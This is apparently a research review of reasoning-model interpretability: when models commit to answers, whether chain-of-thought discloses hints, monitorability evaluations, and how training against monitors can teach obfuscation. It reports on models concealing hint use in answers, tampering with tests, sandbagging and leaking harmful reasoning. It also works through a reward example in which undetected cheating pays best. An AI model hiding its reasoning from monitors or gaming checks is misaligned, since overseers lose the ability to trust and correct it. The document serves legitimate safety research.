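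An early match shows that the model could reach its answer without the rest of the reasoning, but not how firmly it held that answer. Suppose a model is reasoning about which product gives off a poisonous gas when mixed with bleach. When a researcher cuts it off after ten sentences and makes it answer, it answers "B" with a probability of 90%. If the researcher instead lets it continue from the same point 100 times, it might end with "B" in 98 runs or in only 60. Both results are compatible with the same forced answer, but 98 runs would mean the answer was nearly settled, while 60 would mean the model was only leaning towards it.

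### Confident answers that later reasoning overturned

Leanings of this kind are common. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three open models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science problems. They excluded responses where the model could solve the problem without reasoning or where reasoning barely raised its confidence. In the remaining responses, the model's confidence in its answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the *commitment boundary*. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through this model's reasoning, depending on the dataset, but only 13% to 23% for Google's Gemma 4 26B.

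Many responses also contained "mid-guesses", answers that the model would have given with fairly high confidence (69% on average) but later abandoned. A researcher who looked only at confidence could easily mistake a mid-guess for the final answer, because the method tells them apart by comparing each with the answer the model eventually gives. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained probes to recognise the final answer from the model's activations as it reasoned. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe signalled a final answer too early in 6% of responses to the kind of maths problem it was trained on, and in 3% to 20% of responses on other datasets.

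The researchers say the text after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its answer in 95% of cases if the changes came after the boundary and in 61% if they came before. This comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the changes came after the boundary, but had no intact reasoning to read when they came before. With half of the later numbers changed, it kept its answer only 72% of the time, so errors after the boundary can still change the answer.

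An answer can be readable before the reasoning begins and still be open to change. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small chat models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about history contained an anachronism. On the anachronism questions, a probe on the last token before the reasoning ranked the models' eventual answers almost perfectly (at least 98.8% correct). Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its correct answers. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On the anachronism questions, then, the answer was nearly settled before the model wrote its own reasoning, but misleading reasoning supplied by someone else could still change it.

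The probes did much worse on logical deduction, where they ranked answers correctly only 69% to 88% of the time. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found a clearer case with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Before Qwen2.5-7B started its reasoning, no probe could read the value of A with more than 18% accuracy, but accuracy rose above 97% during the reasoning. The researchers then copied in activations from a run on a different problem. Activations copied from the reasoning often changed the final answer to match the other problem, while those copied from the question had little effect. The model apparently had no answer to these problems until it had written out the steps.

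### When the text lags behind the activations

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared forced answering with two other methods on the large open models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. One method was an *attention probe*, which learns which earlier tokens to weight and combines their activations into a prediction. Ordinary probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance. The other method was a monitor, another language model that read the reasoning so far and either named the answer that the reasoning indicated or replied that there wasn't one yet.

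On MMLU, the probe and forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues quantified this with a "performativity rate", the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and monitor's accuracy curves. For R1, the rate was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. With position in the reasoning scaled from 0 to 1, a rate of 0.417 means that the monitor gained roughly 42 percentage points more than the probe over the whole response. Forced answers gave similar rates of 0.505 and 0.010. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its answer could be read from its activations somewhat earlier than from its text.

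In one example, R1 was asked what people had meant by the term "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% confidence to R1's eventual answer before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, which suggests pretence, but a model checking a likely answer could produce the same data. In another example, a question asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 considered how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Stopping R1 when the probe first reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer. Such reversals can't have been very common on MMLU, since stopping R1 when the probe was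 95% confident preserved 97% of its performance and saved 68% of the tokens.

### What backtracking tracks

Phrases like "wait, that's wrong" might mark the moments when a model changes its answer, or they might be a habit of style. Boppana and colleagues had a language model label backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in R1's reasoning on MMLU. In 215 of the 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. The labelled steps made up 2.0% of all steps in those responses and 4.5% in the others. The paper's abstract describes them as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which is too strong for a difference of about two to one.

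The timing of reconsiderations was less consistent. In R1's responses on MMLU, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as elsewhere. R1 did not show this pattern on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. The results also depended heavily on the length of the window and on how large a shift had to be to count. A reconsideration is therefore some evidence that a model was uncertain about the question, but poor evidence that its answer changed at that point.

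### Deciding to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether a model's choice to call a tool, such as a weather service, is already present before it starts to reason. They tested two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. A probe on the activations just before the first reasoning token ranked cases with a tool call above cases without one more than 90% of the time in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and more than 95% in three. Its predictions matched those of a probe at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases.

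Between these two points, accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty. But their probes read one token at a time, an approach that also worked badly in the middle of R1's reasoning, so the dip may partly result from the method.

It is also unclear whether the early probe detects a decision. In some test cases the model had no tools, and in others none of its tools suited the request. A probe that detected only whether a suitable tool was available would predict most choices well. To tell whether the probe detects a decision or just the availability of a suitable tool, one would have to examine cases where the model chose wrongly.

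The steering experiments are better evidence that the direction affects whether the model calls a tool. The researchers took the average difference between early activations in cases with a tool call and cases without one, then added it to the activations or subtracted it from them. At the highest strength, subtracting it stopped 11% to 58% of tool calls, and adding it produced a call in 21% to 79% of cases that originally had none. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices.

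In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool controlled the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the request must concern the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen on this benchmark. They labelled 53 as relying on invented facts or intentions, and the other five as dismissing a constraint the model had acknowledged.

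However, the researchers applied the vector to the prompt and throughout the reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can influence the choice, but not that its value before the first word fixed the outcome. Cox and colleagues also steered at every token of the reasoning, so their causal results have the same limit. Steering only the prompt and letting the model reason normally would test this more directly. Many choices didn't change even with steering throughout, so the tendency can be strong in some cases and weak in others.

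### The final answer or the next word?

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) challenges the inference that a model has decided on an answer if the answer can be read from its activations. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain that name, so a probe that finds an answer at that point may have found only the next word.

To separate the two, they trained two small probes on the same activations, one to predict the candidate the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer. Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of artificial puzzles with several candidate answers, each appearing once and in the same role. They included only responses that ended correctly, and looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. The table shows each probe's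 accuracy, with the chance level in brackets.

| Model and task | Next candidate named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

The chance level is higher for the next candidate because that candidate is always a wrong answer, which leaves one fewer option. The last row is weaker evidence because it includes some positions after the model had already named the answer.

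In a second measurement, Han and colleagues probed Qwen3.5-4B for its final answer around the point in its conclusion where it first wrote that answer. The probe's accuracy was at chance (18.2%) sixteen tokens before that point, rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. Someone who measured only one token before the answer could wrongly conclude that the model had decided, when it was only about to write a name.

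To check whether the probe was too weak to detect the final answer, the researchers added the right candidate's vector to the activations before the wrong one was named. The probe's accuracy on the final answer rose to 97.5% with the vector at full strength and 31.7% at a tenth of that, so it could detect even a fairly faint signal of this kind. The model might still represent its answer in some other form. It might also have had no answer yet, since a probe on the puzzle alone was also at chance. DecisionDepth may be more like the arithmetic problems, where the model works out the answer as it writes, than the easy questions on which other researchers found early answers.

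### A reasoning model with the opposite result

Han and colleagues themselves report a counterexample. They gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode and used attention probes like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. They tested the probes at positions where the next option letter the model would mention differed from its final answer. The probe for the next letter beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer did so by 63.

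Several checks suggest that this second probe was picking up more than recent or upcoming text. It still gained 40 points at positions before the model had mentioned any option, and repeating the most recently mentioned letter would have gained only 17.5. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it wasn't just finding the correct answer. The gap between the two probes is less informative, because the next letter keeps changing during a response and is therefore harder to predict than the final answer, which stays the same.

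The two results differ in model, task, positions and type of probe. The researchers tried to find out which of these mattered by testing two models on both tasks with the same method. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next candidate failed to train properly, so this half of the comparison produced no usable results and doesn't show whether the information is there.

Their causal tests were also inconclusive. In the first, they steered the activations towards a different candidate. To check the method, they did this at the point where the model wrote its answer. Steering should have worked there, but the answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the test.

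In the second test, they replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with activations from just before another candidate's name. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. We would expect this if naming a candidate and choosing an answer were separate, but the test was exploratory and changed only one position in one layer. The model still had access to the puzzle and the rest of its reasoning, and may have recovered from the change.

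### Which earlier claims survive

The challenge weakens claims that depend on probe readings taken close to where the text names an answer. The Python example is one such case, because the probe's reading switched options at about the same time as the text. In the arithmetic study, probe accuracy for each value also rose only a few tokens before the model wrote that value, so the probe could have been picking up the upcoming word. That study's conclusion is safer because it also rests on the experiment that copied activations.

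This objection is much weaker against findings from before the reasoning starts. The first words of a chain of thought aren't usually an answer option or a tool call, so an answer that a probe can read there is unlikely to be the next word. The probe may still be detecting something about the question, as with the missing tools.

Forced answers don't depend on a probe, so the commitment boundary remains a valid description of what a model would answer if someone stopped it. The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* are valid for the same reason, and they support its main finding that R1 could answer many MMLU questions long before its text indicated an answer. None of these methods alone shows that the answer was settled. To show that, a researcher would have to let the model continue many times from the same point, or give it contrary reasoning as Cox and colleagues did.

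### Predicting whether a response will be safe

A safety monitor that detects only a leaning can still be useful if the leaning usually predicts the response. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested this in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, using open models with further training on reasoning, mostly in maths and science. That training had weakened the models' refusals. The task was to predict whether the final response would be safe, given a harmful request and the model's chain of thought.

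They compared a linear probe on activations at the end of the reasoning with several methods that used the text, including language models and classifiers that detect harmful content. The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of responses predicted to be safe that were safe) and recall (the share of safe responses that were predicted to be safe). They also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a method ranks responses across all cut-offs. The table gives both scores on the StrongReject benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 100, and shows the best text method for each score.

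| Model | F1, probe / best text method | Area, probe / best text method |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 / 52.1 | 73.3 / 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 / 46.8 | 58.6 / 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 / 66.6 | 83.1 / 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 / 44.0 | 52.7 / 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 / 52.4 | 54.2 / 61.1 |

The probe had the best F1 score on every model, but on the second measure it was clearly ahead on only two of the five models and behind on the last. The best text methods here were classifiers built to judge harmful responses, so they may have ranked the reasoning fairly well but used a poor cut-off for this task. The probe was trained on examples of the outcome it had to predict.

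Training on the outcome doesn't fully explain the probe's advantage, because a text classifier that Chan and colleagues trained for the same task did worse still, with an F1 of 43.6 on s1.1-7B. GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe on a smaller test when both had the same 100 examples. So did seven graduate students, and those who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews, they seemed to have picked up on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning.

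A model's written reasoning misleads readers mainly because it contains signs of both refusal and compliance. A model may write that a request is illegal and that it shouldn't help, plan an answer anyway, and then either refuse or comply. In one example, s1.1 recognised that a task was illegal and still gave harmful instructions. A reader has to guess whether the model will refuse, and a classifier that looks for harmful content will also flag reasoning that ends in a refusal. The model's activations after it has written both the objection and the plan may show which outcome is more likely.

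The probe may simply be detecting that the model is about to write "I'm sorry", since it reads the last layer at the last token of the reasoning, shortly before the response begins. That would still be useful for blocking a response, but it would not be early evidence of a decision.

The results from unfinished reasoning are less open to this objection. For s1.1-7B, the F1 score was about 50 before any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor becomes reliable after about half of the reasoning. They also trained probes specifically to predict later responses. Given 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning, these probes reached an F1 of 50 to 60 for a response 50 sentences ahead. Given five sentences or fewer, they reached only 35 to 40 at the longest distances. So the early signal shows a tendency, and it becomes more informative as the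 model reasons.

The researchers also had the model write a response after each sentence of its reasoning, but they used these forced responses only to label the data. They could also have compared them with the probe as predictors of the final response. If a model that complies when cut off halfway nearly always complies at the end, a developer could stop it there and read the response, without a probe.

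## Does written reasoning disclose what the final answer leaves out?

A model's written reasoning can show when it settled on an answer and why, and sometimes it includes reasons that the final answer omits. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Whether that is justified depends on *faithfulness*, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers normally have no independent record of what produced an answer, so they introduce a cause themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

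### The hint experiment

The usual procedure is to

1. ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer;
2. ask again with a cue towards another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B";
3. keep the cases where the answer switches to B;
4. count how often the reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes it, they compared similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature, which affected the answer but never appeared in the reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the method to models trained to reason, using six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning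 that mentioned it.

Some of the switches in such experiments may be luck. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 science questions twice without any hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints pointing to the right answers, these 16 switches would have looked like unacknowledged use of the hints. Anthropic's later work corrects for guessing among all the options, but METR objects that a model may rule some out before guessing.

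### Rates that depend on the classifier

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong option chosen at random, which makes it less likely that a model switched to that option by coincidence. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the criterion was broader and the model may have changed in the meantime.

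Young scored the same cases with a second classifier, which looked for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. Its overall rate was 82.6%. The table compares the two classifiers by type of hint. It leaves out a sixth type, which only moved the target option to first place and so added no text for a model to mention.

| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
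|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expected this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models are least open about social pressure, meaning the first two hints, but this holds only for the Sonnet judge. With the other classifier, models acknowledged the professor more often than any other hint. The ranking of models also changes between the classifiers, with Qwen3.5-27B moving from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B from third to ninth, although Young describes it as stable.

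The classifiers disagree partly because they apply different criteria. Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint, while the phrase search accepted any matching mention. A model might write that the professor favours B and that it will check for itself, then argue for B on other grounds. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet might not. A published rate therefore depends on the model, the set of hints and the classifier, so we can learn little about R1 from the difference between its 39% and 74.8% rates.

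### What the answers omitted

The clearest evidence that reasoning can reveal something the answer hides comes from Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a companion study of the same 12 models. It searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". These are the results for 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint:

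| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning omits it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

In more than half of the cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. When an answer mentioned it, the reasoning did too 98.6% of the time, so a reader of the reasoning would gain very little by also searching the answer.

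The share of cases where a model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B followed 819 hints, mentioning 93% of them in its reasoning and none in its answers.

However, much of this omission is not concealment. In most cases from the models with the largest gaps, the answer was a single letter, which leaves out every reason. The prompt had told the models to select exactly one option. The keyword search is also more likely to find a match in the reasoning, because the reasoning is far longer than the answer. Some of the keywords, including "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", could easily occur in reasoning unrelated to a hint.

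Cases where the answer gives a different reason are more informative. On one medical question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. It then chose the hinted option, D, and justified it with an argument about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. Someone reading only the answer would have taken this argument for the model's medical judgement. Young found such cases while reading more than 60 transcripts but doesn't report how common they were.

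It also matters for prediction how often the reasoning mentioned a hint that the model then ignored, but Young doesn't report this. Models followed the hint in under a third of the runs that contained one, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 88% of the runs where they did. If the reasoning also mentioned it in 80% of the runs where they didn't, a mention would be almost no evidence that the hint had influenced the answer.

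### Is silence the same as unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any short verbal account of it must leave things out. In their own hint experiment on three small chat models, at least 80% of the reasoning did not mention the hint, which is a typical result. They then examined the cases that omitted the hint in other ways.

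One test replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In many settings, this changed the answer in over 20% of the cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint, and in up to 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with one type of hint. The reasoning had therefore contributed to the answers that changed.

A second test split the hint's effect in two. Let *p*(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer given a version of the question and a piece of reasoning. Then

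direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(original question, hinted reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

where "hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote when it saw the hint. For example, the hinted answer might start at 10%, rise to 30% when someone adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning, and rise to 35% when someone removes the hint but keeps the reasoning written under its influence. The direct effect would be 20 points and the indirect effect 25. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for every small model and task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

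This is a good reply to the claim that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint never affects the answer. It is much less reassuring for someone who reads the reasoning to learn what influenced the model. A hint might lead a model to write a one-sided case for B, which might then raise the probability of B. The reasoning would have helped cause the answer, but the reader would see only the argument for B, not that the hint prompted it.

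Their third argument is weaker. They sampled up to 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16, though it stayed below 50% for the other two models and hardly rose for the other hints. They take the steady rise as a sign that the samples omitting the hint were incomplete. But this chance has to rise with more samples if mentions ever occur. If each sample independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would contain a mention 89% of the time, whether or not the other samples were incomplete. A monitor also normally has only one sample to read. Anthropic found that reasoning that omitted the hint was longer, which suggests that lack of space isn't the main cause of the omissions.

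Measurement is a problem here too, because the model that judged whether reasoning mentioned a hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis test on reasoning that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusion.

The researchers also applied the logit lens to the attention outputs while models wrote silent reasoning. Words such as "professor" sometimes appeared among the top five tokens, often near the word "answer". Because the researchers selected the positions where these words appeared, these examples don't show how often the activations reveal what the reasoning omits.

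### Behaviour that needs written reasoning

METR replies differently, arguing that a model can understand a hint like "a professor thinks the answer is B" without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in its reasoning. But if a hint takes several steps to decipher, METR argues, the model has to work through them in its reasoning, where a reader can follow them.

To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B hard maths problems with whole-number answers that are nearly impossible to guess. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, and wrote 131 clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin sentence and adding 4,002. In 21,272 runs, the model was given a clue it couldn't solve without reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the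 model plausibly hid both its use of the clue and the steps it took to decipher it.

Under this deliberately relaxed standard, a model passes if it shows the main steps, even if it gives an implausible account of where they came from. Under a stricter standard that requires the model to state that it used a clue, the models often failed even on complex clues.

METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it decide whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It caught 99% even when the clue was so simple that the model never needed to reason about it. Reasoning can therefore reveal a shortcut that the model doesn't acknowledge, perhaps because a correct answer to a competition problem is suspicious when no derivation leads to it.

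These figures are probably too optimistic for ordinary monitoring. The runs with and without clues used different problems and prompts, and METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. Even with the same error rates, if one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, only about 2.5% of the detector's alarms would be genuine. METR also expects reasoning to be a poor guide to simple behaviour, such as letting an applicant's ethnicity affect the review of a CV or acting slightly differently in a test. This last limitation is serious for anyone trying to measure evaluation awareness.

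Despite this dispute, reasoning that doesn't mention an influence is still weak evidence that the influence was absent, especially if the model could use it without working anything out. Reasoning also usually contains evidence that the answer lacks. But the percentages aren't sound general measures of a model's honesty, and reasoning that omits an influence may still have contributed to the answer.

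### Unsafe reasoning, safe answers and the reverse

Disclosure in the reasoning matters more when the content left out of the answer is dangerous. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, drawn from seven collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and real conversations. Two judge models scored the reasoning and the answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). The researchers averaged the two judges' scores and treated a text as unsafe if it scored at least 4 on any principle. They call unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer a *leak*, and safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer an *escape*.

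In one leak, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B how to poison someone's food. The model reasoned about types of poison, dosage and ways to avoid detection, then refused and suggested a crisis line. In one escape, a user asked the same model for recipes that might exist in the video game *Half-Life 2*. Its reasoning was harmless and sorted game items into categories, but its answer gave instructions for real weapons.

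Both were rare. The table shows eight of the 15 models.

| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84% | 0.79% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

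Li and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning was, on average, less safe than the answer in every model, but the differences were at most 0.028 points on the five-point scale, and most prompts raised little concern at either stage. Among severe cases, escapes outnumbered leaks in six of 15 models, including four of the five closed ones. For those six models, a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed unsafe answers more often than one that read only the answer would have missed unsafe reasoning.

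Rates this low are sensitive to errors by the judges. If the reasoning scores 4 and the answer scores 3.5, the case counts as a leak, though the two texts may be almost equally harmful. Li and colleagues compared the judges with three people on 80 samples and found that the judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. But a sample of 80 would probably contain no leaks from a model that leaks on one in 1,000 prompts. Closed models are also hard to compare with open ones because, as Young notes, developers of closed models may process the reasoning before outsiders see it.

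A developer could apply a safety filter to the reasoning as well as the answer, but current filters are worse at judging reasoning. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 filters on 5,000 responses from four small models, two of which had been modified to remove refusals. Fourteen of the filters were worse at judging reasoning than at judging either prompts or final answers. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, for example, had an F1 score of 83.6 on answers and 75.7 on reasoning.

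### Is a rejected thought a warning or a safeguard?

A passage about poisons before a refusal could come from a model that is inclined to help and only narrowly holds back. It could also come from a model that reliably declines, where the passage is part of how the model recognises the harm. Hazardous words in a middle layer are ambiguous in the same way.

In some weaker models, the check seems to rarely work. On a separate set of 2,000 prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced unsafe reasoning 354 times. If unsafe reasoning led to a safe answer as often there as in the main set (0.84% of prompts), only about 17 of those cases ended safely. An unsafe answer would then follow unsafe reasoning about 95% of the time, making the reasoning a very good warning of an unsafe answer. It might be a poor warning in a model that nearly always gives a safe answer after unsafe reasoning.

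A single rejection can't show which kind of model one has. As with forced answers, a researcher would have to sample many continuations from the same point to measure how reliable the check is. To learn about other conditions, the researcher could group refused requests by whether the model's reasoning was harmful, reword them all, and compare how often the model now complies in each group. If the rates are equal, the harmful reasoning doesn't improve the forecast. Li and colleagues ran neither test.

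Until someone does, a leak is evidence that a model can produce the harmful content and that it refused only after producing it. This order may be a weakness, because a model that has to answer immediately or continue a prefill might never reach the refusal. If users can read the reasoning, the leak has already given them the information, whatever the model is disposed to do next.

### Measuring monitorability instead

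OpenAI has largely stopped asking whether reasoning is faithful. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) instead measures *monitorability*, or how well a monitor can predict a given property of a model's behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, illustrate the difference between faithfulness and monitorability with long multiplication. If a model skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, its reasoning doesn't describe the whole computation, but a monitor with the same knowledge can still follow the reasoning. Reasoning can also be faithful but impossible to monitor, if it contains the relevant information in a form the monitor can't interpret.

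OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect the change's influence in the reasoning.
- **Process.** A problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property.** Researchers can establish something about the output independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

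The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned more could roughly match a larger one that reasoned less, and was easier to monitor. The main exception was a test of sycophancy, where monitorability was very low. This fits METR's expectation that simple influences needn't show up in the reasoning.

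OpenAI also tried asking models afterwards whether they had, for example, meaningfully used a hint. Monitoring improved, but less so when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. So even when models were asked directly, their reasoning contained information that their answers left out.

The scores can mislead when the behaviour is rare. In the intervention tests, researchers compare 30 runs with the change and 30 without. Even if the change has no effect, the behaviour will look more common with it in many problems by chance, and OpenAI's original method kept these problems. On a test for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, the score appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, rather than learned to hide it, so the test was penalising the monitor for missing something that wasn't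 there. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to compute the score. With this correction, too few valid problems remain late in training to report a score.

Outside researchers who worked with the released tests have found further flaws. The correction leaves a different set of questions for each model, so two models' scores may not be comparable. On one set of 500 maths problems, only 3% to 5% qualified on average. Hint tests also measure whether a model reports an influence, which is different from detecting misconduct.

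The coding tests involve behavior closer to misconduct, but their labels are unreliable. They set a supposedly impossible limit on a program's length or running time and treat any program that passes as cheating. In one task with a limit of 96 characters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. In another, it decided that a 20-character limit must be a typo and changed the test, which is more ambiguous. When the researchers counted only tampering without a good rationale as cheating, the monitor's scores on the length tests rose by about 17 percentage points.

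## Does training change these signals without changing the behaviour behind them?

Monitorability tests measure a model at one point in its training. If a developer then rewards the model for scoring well on a monitor, the monitor's readings may improve because the model behaves better or because the readings no longer reveal what it does. *Obfuscation* is a change that makes a signal look harmless while the behaviour it used to indicate continues. This is roughly the reverse of the DangerLens result, where traces of earlier harmful training remained in the activations after the harmful behaviour had stopped.

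### What the reward can distinguish

Reinforcement learning samples answers from a model, scores them and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a coding model can pass its tests by cheating, which scores 1, while honest solutions score 0.7 on average because they sometimes fail. If the developer subtracts a penalty of λ = 0.5 whenever a monitor detects cheating, detected cheating scores 0.5, which is less than the honest average, but undetected cheating still scores highest, at 1.

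How far training lets the model move from its starting point also affects whether it learns to cheat undetected. Developers often add a second penalty, β times the KL divergence between the new model and the original. If the original model gave some kind of answer with probability *q*, the penalty for making that kind of answer nearly certain is about β · ln(1/*q*). Suppose the original model cheats detectably 90% of the time, is honest almost 10% of the time, and cheats undetectably once in a million answers. The table shows the reward for each behaviour minus this penalty.

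| λ | β | Detected cheating | Honesty | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
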